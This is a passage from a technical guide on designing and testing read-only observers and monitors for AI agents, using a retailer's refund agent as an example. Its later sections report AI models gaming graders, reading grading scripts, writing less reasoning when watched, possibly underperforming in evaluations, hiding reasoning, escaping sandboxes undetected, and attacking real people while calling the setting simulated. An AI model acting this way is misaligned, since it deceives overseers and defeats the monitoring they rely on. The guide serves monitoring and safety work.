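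His design has a controller and an episodic memory. In his example, the controller steers a simulated agent through a crowd. The agent needs both company and independence. Each pass through the controller's loop has 20 steps. The controller sorts the scene into a category such as "moderately crowded", works out which needs are unmet, and checks the memory for similar scenes. It combines the two sources to favour a general policy, such as seeking others out or avoiding them, and turns that policy into a movement. Afterwards it judges how well the movement worked and stores the episode.

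The memory never hands over the stored episodes themselves. It finds the most similar ones and returns two summaries, an average of the feelings attached to them and a set of policy hints weighted by past success. Borotschnig calls the result a "hunch". The Safe Interface Contract then sets five conditions:

- **SIC-1, one reader.** Outside the memory, only the controller may read an episode.
- **SIC-2, clean keys.** The key that the controller uses to search the memory may depend only on the current observation. It may not contain identity, time or emotion.
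- **SIC-3, no life story.** Maintenance inside the memory may not produce autobiographical summaries across episodes in any place the controller reads.
- **SIC-4, separate learning.** The system does not train after deployment. In any earlier training, stored episodes may not influence how other modules learn, and records that contain episode data may not train any module.
- **SIC-5, one read step and one write step.** The controller reads the memory only at step 6, in a single pass with bounded output, and writes to it only at step 20.

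Each condition blocks a feature that worries Borotschnig. A memory with many readers could act as a shared workspace, which some theories treat as central to consciousness, so SIC-1 allows only one. Several conditions would also be useful to an overseer. SIC-1 and SIC-5 let an auditor check two points in the loop instead of searching all 20 steps for memory access. SIC-2 treats the search key as something that could carry information, the same worry that led the retailer to rule out queries. SIC-4 covers training data, a route that a list of file permissions would miss.

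The contract is not read-only, though, and none of its components is an observer. The controller acts, and at the end of every pass it writes an episode that may shape its later choices. Borotschnig regards the controller as frozen because its numerical settings stay fixed, and explicitly distinguishes storing episodes from learning that changes those settings. Under the definitions used for the refund agent, stored episodes that affect later behaviour count as parameters, so the agent's behaviour can still change while the controller is frozen.

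One of his permitted modifications, M1, shows how far the two purposes differ. M1, which he compares to sleep, is a maintenance job that prunes old episodes and revises the success scores of others based on what happened later. He lists its impact on the loop as "none", since the controller still reads at step 6 and writes at step 20. That is correct for the interface, but the controller now receives different hunches and may act differently, so the job would violate noninterference if an observer ran it. A retailer would have the same problem if it let its observer prune and revise the agent's notes overnight.

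Two other modifications do less to the memory. M2 adds a "mood", a running average of recent feelings:

new mood = γ × old mood + (1 − γ) × current feeling

With γ between 0.9 and 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 10 to 100 steps. The mood stays inside the controller, which never stores it in an episode or uses it to search. M3 gives each agent fixed settings that resemble personality traits. The published supplement contains two more modifications, M4 and M5.

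Borotschnig shows that at least one system can meet the contract, but that system is deliberately primitive, with hand-set rules and no language or planning. He warns that learned components might break the conditions without any change to the declared interfaces. For example, a trained network that produces the search key could encode the agent's history in what looks like a description of the current scene. Applying a similar contract to a language model raises this problem from the start, because the model's summaries are learned too.

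### Two designs that let the watcher write

A designer may decide that a read-only observer is too slow. Two recent systems let the observer intervene while the component it watches is working, and they differ mainly in how much the observer can change.

Manir and Oates (2025), in *One Model, Two Minds*, built a system that answers questions about what people believe. It uses a test from child psychology in which Sally puts a toy in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to predict where Sally will look. A fast network gives a habitual answer. A slower, deliberative network reads that answer, all of the fast network's parameters (θ) and a description of the situation, and predicts a change to the parameters (Δθ). The system runs the fast network again with the changed parameters and blends the two results:

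final score = g × (score with θ + Δθ) + (1 − g) × (score with θ)

A third network chooses the weight g, between 0 and 1. Manir and Oates call this network a gate, but it does not approve anything. The deliberative network breaks the first of the two rules because it alters what the fast network computes. However, the fast network uses the changed parameters for only one answer, and its stored parameters stay the same.

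The gain is immediate correction. In situations left out of training, the full system averaged 90 per cent accuracy over five runs, while versions missing a part of it scored 50 per cent or less, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. However, the tasks were very small, and the full system's results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The design gives up a clear limit on the deliberative network's influence. In one experiment, Manir and Oates kept the facts the same and changed only whether the situation was framed as negative, neutral or positive. The fast network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01 each time, and the deliberative side gave it 1.00.

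| Frame | Weight g | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Neutral | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Positive | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.13 was enough to reverse the answer because the system blends raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, so a very large score can dominate even with a small weight. An overseer who saw only the weight would badly underestimate the influence. The experiment also shows that an irrelevant cue can decide whether a correct intervention takes effect.

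Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, allows the watcher far less. Gubernaut is a control layer meant to keep a language model calm when a user insults or flatters it. A small model reads each incoming message and rates its intensity (I) from 0 to 1 and its valence (v), or emotional tone, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. Ordinary code measures how repetitive the conversation has become. The controller receives these three numbers and no text. It calculates a level of provocation,

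P = I × max(0, −v)

and adds a multiple of P to a running total called arousal, from which it subtracts a fixed amount each turn. A message with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.5 gives a P of 0.4, while an equally intense but friendly message gives 0.

The controller then picks one of four postures: normal, inhibited, a fresh start for conversations that are going in circles, and recovery after an attack has ended. Each posture consists of a fixed instruction to the model that writes the reply and a limit on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The controller cannot write an instruction of its own. Its contract could state that, once the posture is known, nothing else about the controller affects the reply:

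P(B | x, posture, anything else in the controller) = P(B | x, posture)

This is noninterference with one named exception, which can carry at most 2 bits per turn because there are only four postures. The controller is deterministic and logs every turn, so an auditor with its settings can recompute each choice from the three numbers.

Sharma tested Gubernaut on four language models and had each model judge the replies of all four. The replies with Gubernaut were judged calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma compared them with replies from the same models under a plain assistant prompt, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect needs a controller. Sharma had not yet tested a fixed instruction to stay calm. In an earlier trial on development models, a fault in the test software stopped the valence figure from reaching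 the controller, so the inhibited posture never engaged, but the results still met the target. Sharma attributes this to the calm default posture and other fixed parts of the design.

Keeping text away from the controller stops anyone from giving it instructions directly, but a user can still influence the numbers. Sharma acknowledges that a hostile message in a warm tone may register as friendly. The model that writes the reply also reads the user's text, so it can ignore its posture.

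The retailer could borrow from either design for the 400 requests a day that score between 0.6 and 0.7. An observer that adjusted a temporary copy of the agent's parameters for each request could respond to an unforeseen kind of fraud. However, reviewers would need the exact adjustment to reproduce any decision, and would have no list of possible adjustments to examine in advance. An observer limited to "proceed", "ask for a photo" and "send to a person" would be easier to approve, because staff could test all three on recorded cases before launch, but it would have no suitable response to a problem those options don't cover. Either observer could stop a bad refund before the agent paid it, whereas an observer under the read-only contract would find the refund in the next morning's copy, after payment.

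## Enforcing the contract and testing that it holds

The retailer can put its read-only contract into a prompt, into program code, or into the wiring between two machines. The weaker methods work only if the observer cooperates and its code has no mistakes. The stronger ones can hold even if an attacker takes over the observer, but they cost more, and some delay the data the observer receives.

An instruction in the observer's prompt is the weakest way to enforce the contract, because the observer keeps all its tools. Models often obey such instructions. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a paper on commands that let agents operate ordinary software, told a model not to use any command that inspects the file it was editing. An audit of all 368 tasks found no violations, although some tasks needed those commands. In one, the model turned a chair by 180 degrees without checking which way it faced,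 and the chair ended up at right angles to the required direction.

In that test, however, nobody tried to get the model to break the rule. An observer that reads customers' messages may encounter text written to do that. An instruction also has no effect on the ordinary code around the model, such as a library that locks every file it opens.

### Shallow and deep read-only access

A programmer can go further and freeze the object that holds the agent's state, which works well against accidental changes. ADK-TS, a framework for building agents in TypeScript, has a *ReadonlyContext* that gives monitoring code a frozen snapshot of the session. Any attempt to write to the snapshot raises an error.

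The protection from freezing an object depends on what the object contains. According to MDN's *Object.freeze()*, JavaScript's freeze command covers only an object's own immediate properties. Suppose the refund agent's frozen state holds a doubt score of 0.65 and a reference to a customer record, meaning the record's address in memory. The observer cannot change the score, but it can follow the reference and edit the customer's notes, which the agent will then read. Such read-only access is *shallow*, whereas *deep* read-only access prevents the observer from changing anything it can reach, however many references it follows.

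MDN gives a recipe for deep freezing, which freezes every nested object. The basic version never finishes if two objects refer to each other. JavaScript also cannot freeze the arrays that programs use for large blocks of raw numbers, so an engineer could not protect a network's activations this way. Freezing acts on the original state rather than a copy, so it would stop the agent from updating its own state. The designer has to copy the state first, including the nested objects, and freeze the copy.

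### Interfaces without write methods

Another option is to give the observer an interface with no write methods. Code that uses ADK-TS's read-only context must obtain a different type of context to change the session, and the read-only context also gives no access to the memory and session services. Google's *Class ReadonlyContext*, from a similar Java framework, returns unmodifiable views of the session's state and events. But it also has a method that returns the run's invocation context, so a reviewer would need to check what the observer could change through that object.

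VideoSDK's *Module agents.llm.context.readonly* describes a chat history that one agent can share with another. Adding, inserting or deleting a message through it raises an error. The source code shows that the object holds the original list of messages, "a view, not a copy", and Python does not prevent other code in the same program from editing that list directly. The interface therefore prevents changes by an observer that uses only the intended methods, but not by one that can run its own code.

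An interface can also block the write too late. Cloudflare's *Readonly connections*, which documents a toolkit for agents, describes connections that receive updates to an agent's state but cannot change it. The toolkit enforces this only inside setState(), the method that saves a change. Suppose the refund agent has a method that emails a customer and then records the email in its state. If an observer with a read-only connection calls that method, the email goes out, but setState() then raises an error and the email is never recorded. Cloudflare advises developers to write the state first, or to check whether the connection is read-only before doing anything with outside effects.

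Cloudflare's sample code also has a promote() method that makes the caller's own connection writable. The method never calls setState(), so the block does not apply to it. A developer who copied the sample without adding a check would let every read-only caller give itself write access.

### Separate processes, copies and one-way links

All of these interfaces can fail because the observer runs in the same program as the agent, or can call the agent's methods. If the observer runs as a separate process, the operating system prevents it from accessing the agent's memory. The agent's program has to serialise any data it shares, writing it as a sequence of bytes from which the observer's program builds its own copy. Any reference the observer follows in that copy then leads only to another part of the copy.

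Temporal's *ToolContextSnapshot*, a class in a toolkit for long-running workflows, gives a tool a snapshot of the session. When the tool runs as a separate activity, the snapshot is serialised across the boundary, so the tool's edits do not affect the original session. When a developer runs the same tool locally, the snapshot is passed in memory and its nested values may be the session's live ones, so an edit can corrupt the session. The same code can therefore have deep read-only access in one setting and only shallow read-only access in the other. The serialised snapshot also contains the whole session state, including entries the tool never reads. At the retailer, sending those extra entries would break the contract's limit on fields even if the observer changed nothing.

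The process also needs its own credentials, or it could still write through the agent's account and open connections. The retailer should give it an account that can read the trace table and do nothing else. Even then, a long query could lock or slow the database the agent needs.

A nightly copy removes that problem, and so does a replica, a second database that receives each change from the main one. However, the observer could still affect the agent through the copying process. If the main database waits for the replica to confirm every change, an observer that overloads the replica slows down refunds, so the main database should send changes without waiting. The observer must also have no control over the copying job, which has access to the agent's data.

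The strongest method is a one-way hardware link, often called a data diode. It has a transmitter on the agent's side, a receiver on the observer's side, and no physical channel back, so a stolen password or a bug on the observer's side cannot open a path back through it. However, the receiver cannot send a request for a lost record, and proposals need some other route to the gate, which the designer must restrict separately. The diode also does not stop a manager from reading the observer's report and editing the threshold. For refunds of up to 50 euros, a separate account and a nightly copy are probably enough.

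### Reading a neural network without changing it

Some observers read activations instead of traces, which is possible only if the retailer runs the model itself. In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, an engineer can attach a "hook", a function that runs each time a layer has computed its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the layer's output (PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). The usual tool for reading activations can therefore also change them. A safer design uses a short, fixed hook that copies the activations, returns nothing, and leaves the analysis to another process.

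Training opens a further route. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations, such as whether a refund request is fraudulent. To train it, an engineer calculates a loss, which measures the probe's errors, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss. Let θ be the network's weights, φ the probe's weights, and h(θ) the activations. The loss L depends on φ directly and on θ through h. Unless the engineer prevents it, the gradient passes back through h, and training changes the network as well as the probe. Stopping the gradient means treating h as a constant, so that

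∂L/∂θ = 0

while the probe can still learn through ∂L/∂φ.

PyTorch's detach operation does this, but the result shares its storage with the original, according to *torch.Tensor.detach*. If the probe's code overwrites a number in the detached activations, the number changes in the network too. To prevent this, the engineer also has to clone the activations, which takes more memory. In a forum thread, *What’s the difference between Tensor.clone.detach()*, a user measured 0.4 gigabytes in use for one large matrix, the same amount after detaching it, and 0.7 after cloning it.

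In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) deliberately let gradients flow from a probe into a simulated agent. The probe predicted from the agent's working memory whether a stimulus had appeared, and its loss trained the agent to keep that information in memory. The refund agent's weights do not change while it works, so its designer needs to stop gradients only if the retailer trains the model with a probe attached. Even with gradients stopped, the probe can still affect the model if its outputs are used to choose training data.

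### Reading from an event log

An observer can avoid the agent's live state altogether if the agent records everything it does. *The Log is the Agent* (May 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system in which the log is the only authoritative record and nobody edits the agent's state directly. The software calculates the state from the log, one event at a time:

state after event n = update(state after event n − 1, event n)

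Anyone with a copy of the log can rebuild the state at any point. An observer therefore needs only that copy and can edit its reconstruction without affecting the agent.

The observer should not be able to add to the original log. In *L3M*, a single process appends to an agent's log, and everything else, including the user, posts signals to a queue. That process records the signals that are consistent with the log and determines what the agent must do next. This keeps the log orderly, but a signal from an observer could still trigger a call to the model, so the contract must also prevent the observer from posting to the queue.

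Because a model's answers vary, ActiveGraph stores each one under a hash, a short code calculated from the full request. During a *replay*, the system returns the stored answer to any request with the same hash instead of making a new call. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's rules and reports the first event that differs from the record.

Strict replay lets the retailer test the observer without calling the live model. The retailer can replay Tuesday's refunds with the observer running, and if the observer's note has slipped into the agent's prompt, the hash changes and the replay stops there. But because the replay uses stored answers, it can't detect any effect on the live model. An observer that overloaded the model's server could change the agent's real answers and still pass.

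A *fork* copies the log up to a chosen event and runs the agent live from there. Changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires new model calls only from step 150 on. Two forks from the same event, one with the observer and one without, start from the same state. *The Log is the Agent* also suggests, without evaluating the idea, that self-improving agents could try out rule changes in forks.

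The follow-up, by the same author, shows how much a fork can leave out. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, checked 317,296 possible fork points in 5,540 logs. The software could rebuild the state at every one, but could not always continue safely:

| Fork points | Can the run continue? |
|---|---|
| 160,076 | Yes |
| 120,969 | Only if the system reuses stored model answers and does not ask again |
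| 36,251 | No, because the log stops between a request to the model and its answer |

None of the 121 forks that users made came after a call to an outside service, so the evidence that the middle group can work comes mainly from one staged test with a simulated model. A fork also cannot undo anything in the outside world. If the agent paid a refund at step 160, a fork from step 150 does not include the payment, but the customer still has the money, and the new run may pay it again. The retailer should connect its test runs to a dummy payment service.

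Nakajima also describes a kind of influence that repeated replays can miss. One rule emits the event "left ready" and another emits "right ready". When "left ready" arrives, a third rule records 0 or 1 to show whether "right ready" has already arrived. The result therefore depends on the order of the events, even though no two rules write to the same item. If the system always handles events in the same order, every replay gives the same result and the dependence stays hidden. Testers should therefore vary when the observer runs relative to the agent.

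### Comparing runs with the observer on and off

The direct test of noninterference is to run the agent on the same requests with and without the observer. At the retailer, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the same starting state and parameters for each recorded request.
2. Run every request twice with the observer off, to learn how often the agent disagrees with itself.
3. Run every request again with the observer on, and compare decisions, amounts, tool calls and timing.
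4. Repeat the comparison with a deliberately leaky observer, such as one that leaves a note in the agent's prompt, to confirm that the test can detect a leak.

Suppose the runs without the observer always match, and 3,000 paired runs with the observer on and off show no difference either. The true rate of changed runs, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no change in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

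(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 pairs, the rate of changed runs is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At 10,000 requests a day, that could mean up to ten changed decisions a day. By the same rule, the 368 tasks without a violation in *A Decade in a Day* are compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.8 per cent, or about three violations a year for an observer that runs once a day.

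The test's sensitivity depends on which requests the engineer chooses as well as how many. An observer is most likely to change decisions that were already close, such as those on the 400 requests a day that score between 0.6 and 0.7. A random sample of 3,000 requests contains only about 120 of these, so the test can rule out only rates of changed decisions above 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, for that group. If the engineer instead draws all 3,000 from the close cases, the limit for them falls to 0.1 per cent, or less than one changed decision a day.

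The rule works only if runs without the observer match each other. If they disagree 2 per cent of the time, the engineer must look for a rise above 2 per cent. By the standard calculation, detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points with 80 per cent probability would take more than 300,000 pairs of each kind. Reducing the background disagreement takes much less work.

### Timing and load

Some of that noise comes from the server that runs the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks on several models, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time. It compared runs with prefix caching on and off. This common feature reuses earlier calculations when a new prompt begins like an old one. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every word and every reported probability. With it on, reused calculations could give a different result from fresh ones, because computers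 round slightly differently when they add numbers in another order. For one model on one server program, reused and fresh calculations diverged in 37.4 per cent of tasks at full 16-bit precision and 82.5 per cent when the weights were compressed to four bits.

The number of requests on the server can have a similar effect. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation behind an answer may therefore depend on which other requests share the server. Graphics processors are not random in themselves. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times with identical results.

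Neither paper tested an observer, but one that uses the agent's model server would add to both the cache and the load, so it could change a refund decision without sending the agent any message. An observer can also change decisions by causing delays. If the agent waits five seconds for an order record and then passes the request to an employee, an observer that slows the order database will lengthen the staff's queue.

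Engineers can remove much of this noise for testing by switching off prefix reuse, or by using a server mode that calculates each answer the same way regardless of the batch, such as the one in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Doing so slows the server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens (word fragments) a second normally, but only about 415 when one request needed consistent processing.

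A quiet test server also removes the effect of load, which the engineer may want to find. A match there shows that the observer does not alter the agent's inputs, but it is weak evidence about the busy production server. The retailer can avoid this problem by giving the observer its own model server and database copy. If the observer and the agent must share these, the engineer should repeat the test at normal traffic, measure the delay on each request, and count time-outs separately.

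### Removing or corrupting the observer

A simpler test is to break the observer and see whether the agent still does its job. An engineer can remove the observer to see whether the agent needs it to run, or corrupt its output, for example by making it report fraud at random, to see whether the agent depends on its reports. Making the observer hang while it has a file open may also expose a lock that a clean shutdown would release.

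Phua's December 2025 study includes an experiment of this type on small simulated agents. Each agent moved through a grid, identified a cue, and bet on whether its answer was right. A component called the self-model read the agent's working memory and intended action, and was the only source of the confidence behind the bet. Phua trained 20 agents, then tested each with the self-model intact and with the self-model's output replaced by zeros.

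| | Self-model on | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, the agents answered almost as well, but their score for telling their right answers from their wrong ones fell to 0.50, which is what guessing would give. Replacing the self-model's output with noise also reduced that score to about 0.50.

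Accuracy stayed stable largely because Phua connected the agents' actions directly to working memory, bypassing the self-model. The experiment therefore confirms that this separation worked, but doesn't show that monitors are harmless in general. Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching turned some right answers to maths problems wrong and some wrong ones right, with no detectable change in the total. An engineer at the retailer should therefore compare individual refunds as well as the overall error rate.

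Removing an observer after training also cannot undo what it did during training. In another of Phua's experiments, agents without a self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when random noise in their working memory reached about 4 per cent of the signal's size. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 75 per cent even at 50 per cent noise, including when Phua switched it off for the test. Phua does not isolate the cause, but training with the self-model may have changed the rest of the agent.

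## When observation changes behaviour anyway

Suppose the retailer has enforced every clause of its contract. The observer reads a nightly copy from its own account, runs on its own server, and has no write access to anything the agent uses. It can still change the agent through a *feedback path*, an indirect write path through which an observer's findings influence what it observes. Findings can reach the agent when managers repeat them, search tools retrieve reports, or engineers train new versions of the agent on the observer's verdicts. The agent may also behave differently because it has information that an observer exists, even if no finding ever reaches it.

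### An agent that believes it is watched

An agent can learn that it is being observed or tested from a line in its standing instructions, or infer it from a payment service that looks like a dummy. Language models often mention this possibility in their written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents its results, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, gives many of the figures. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of episodes.

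That figure counts thoughts about being tested, in one test of one model. A model can mention a possible test and still act as it would have otherwise. 凤凰网 also reports a finding from OpenAI that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This is closer to what an overseer needs to know, because being told about the monitor changed what the agents did and left a monitor that reads reasoning with less to read.

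The on/off test of noninterference would miss this effect. It switches the observer on and off while the agent's information stays the same, so an agent that always assumes it has an audience passes. The retailer needs a second comparison, with the observer off both times:

P(B | x, told of an observer) = P(B | x, told of none)

Any difference in behaviour must come from the message, since no observer is running. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a capable model may recognise the message as part of a test.

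Suppose someone at the retailer adds a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that an auditor checks every decision. The threshold stays at 0.7 and the customers are the same, but the number of requests scoring 0.7 or more rises from 300 a day to 380. If requests arrive independently, chance moves the daily count by about √300, or 17, so it does not explain a rise of 80. The new line has made the agent score more cautiously, although nobody thought of it as a parameter change.

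Knowing what the monitor looks for can matter more than knowing that it exists. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes both kinds of knowledge in its definition of evaluation awareness. The retailer's observer receives amounts and fixed codes but never the customers' own words. An agent that knew this could record its worst refunds under a code that the observer rarely flags.

Awareness can distort a test in either direction. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces. The opposite error occurred at AISI in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated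 the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. The retailer should do the same if its agent pays absurd refunds in a test run and explains that the money is not real, because the agent could give the same explanation when the money is real.

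More realistic tests reduce the problem. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and backs them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard, but the company admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect. The retailer could replay real requests and make its dummy payment service respond as slowly and erratically as the real one. It could also tell the agent at all times that someone may check any decision, without saying which. The agent would then have the same information whether or not someone was checking, and it may be more careful. The retailer would still not know what the agent would do if it concluded that nobody was checking.

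### Findings that come back as text

Suppose the observer's weekly report states that many late-parcel claims look doubtful, and a manager pastes it into the company's help pages, which the refund agent can search. The agent retrieves the report while handling a late parcel and gives the request a higher score. The next week, the observer counts more doubtful late-parcel claims and reports that the pattern is getting stronger.

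A small calculation shows how far this can go. Assume that 100 such claims a week would look doubtful without any report, and that every 10 claims in one report lead the agent to mark 5 extra claims the following week. Then

count next week = 100 + 0.5 × count this week

The count rises from 100 to 150, then 175, then about 188, and settles at 200. By then, half of what the observer finds is caused by its own reports. If every 10 reported claims produced 10 or more extra ones, the count would keep growing until the agent marked every late-parcel claim as doubtful.

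Borotschnig's design for emotion-like control requires the system's reports about itself to be strictly one-way. The system may produce telemetry about its own condition, such as a fear level of 0.8, and even sentences about its feelings, but it must never use these reports as inputs to its scoring, memory keys, routing or learning. He worries that a system that reads reports about its own internal states has begun to represent those states, which some theories associate with consciousness. An overseer can adopt the rule for a simpler reason, which is that a report fed back into the system could create the evidence that appears to confirm it.

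The rule includes a check for "telemetry leakage", in which an auditor traces whether the system's inputs include its own state variables and whether anyone has reused debugging text or dashboards in training. The second can easily happen by accident. A data team at the retailer might export a dashboard table to train next year's model without noticing that one column holds the observer's verdicts. That would also break the training data part of the Safe Interface Contract, even though no component wrote to another.

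The retailer can check for leaks by planting a marker. Each week the observer puts a new meaningless string into its report, and an engineer searches for it in the agent's prompts, notes, search results and training files. A match proves that the report has got through, but the search can miss a leak, because a manager who summarises the report in her own words passes on the message without the string.

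Borotschnig also suggests shuffling or trimming the histories that a system reads and testing whether its decisions stay the same. An engineer could adapt this check to catch paraphrases by removing every passage about late-parcel fraud from the agent's retrieved documents, rerunning the same requests and comparing the decisions. In the example above, deleting the reports would bring the count back from 200 to 100 in the following week. Borotschnig calls his audit indicators preliminary, and trimming has a weakness, since some of the removed passages may come from staff who noticed real fraud for themselves.

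People are harder to test than documents. Employees who have read the report may refuse more late-parcel claims, and the agent may later use those refusals as precedents. The retailer could withhold the report in randomly chosen weeks and see whether the refusals change. It cannot make the reporting completely one-way, because a report that never influences anyone is useless. A workable version of the rule lets the report lead to lasting changes in the agent only through a proposal at the gate.

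### Verdicts that become training signals

The refund agent's weights do not change while it works, but the retailer may train a successor. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for making a model better at a task. The model attempts the task many times, a program called the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. An engineer who wants fewer bad refunds might subtract something from the score whenever the observer objects. In the simplest form of the method, each attempt then changes the weights in proportion to

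(task score − λ × flag) × ∇ log P(actions)

The flag is 1 if the observer objects and 0 if it does not, λ is the penalty for a flag, and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make those actions more likely. The observer therefore influences every update, even though it has no access to the weights. Stopping gradients between the observer and the agent does not prevent this, because the flag enters the update as an ordinary number.

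Suppose an agent scores 1 for closing a request and loses λ = 1 if the monitor flags the refund as bad. A flagged bad refund then scores 0, while a good refund and a bad refund that the monitor misses both score 1. Penalising what a monitor flags can therefore teach the agent to hide the bad behaviour, because hiding it scores as well as giving it up.

Whether a model learns to hide something depends partly on whether it can, and AISI's tests suggest that recent models can hide more than earlier ones. 凤凰网 gives several results:

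- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when someone instructs them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the barrier without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15 per cent.

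The last figure leaves out the episodes in which the model refused, which made up 64 per cent of the total, so undetected escapes happened in about 0.45 × 0.36, or 16 per cent, of all episodes. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex operations. In most of these tests, the model was instructed to do what was being tested, so the results measure ability and provide little evidence of how often a model would hide something unprompted.

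If the observer's flags fall but bad refunds stay about as common, that is a sign that the retailer's agent has learned to hide them from the observer. After training, flags fall from 300 a week to 60, but staff who check 500 randomly chosen refunds by hand find 19 bad ones, compared with 20 before.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A grader can be the scoring program in training, the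 judge in an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment, so the definition covers the retailer's observer.

To measure that dependence, the researchers change the belief and check whether the behaviour changes too. They train the model further on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as though the claim were true. The documents state what somebody prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well, since the model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test.

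Early trials with one belief at a time failed because changing any one party's preference also changed the test model's estimate of everyone else's. The researchers had built the model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents have the grader wanting a feature and, say, the users wanting its opposite. In a second copy the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of answers with the feature, the measure is

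gap = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R ÷ (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when R is already close to 0 or 1.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. The method itself may also be biased towards the grader. A constant bias would make every model look more reward-seeking than it is, but would not by itself make reward-seeking appear to rise during training.

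The researchers took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three matters of coding style, six pairings of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. Results for pairings without the grader barely changed. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

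Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the preferences are reversed | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
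|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promises about as often as it did when it believed the grader wants the task done. Believing that the grader wants honesty changed that rate a great deal. The gap between the rates is more informative than the individual rates, because documents about honesty may make any model more honest, and both beliefs lowered the early checkpoint's rate. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

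Reinforcement learning appears to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed about its grader. For the retailer, this means that training on verdicts may strengthen the effect of believing that someone is watching. Training that rewards cheating may strengthen it more. In versions of gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to exploit their tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points to 86. The size of the effect varies a lot, however, and in another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

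The study has limits as evidence about a deployed agent. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, all came from one run, and did mostly coding tasks. The researchers also did not train any model against a monitor, so applying the findings about graders in general to the retailer's observer is an inference. They checked several other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

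Some of the o3 checkpoints also searched for the grading script and read it. The retailer can likewise watch for an agent that looks up the observer's criteria when no refund request calls for it.

### What the laboratories report

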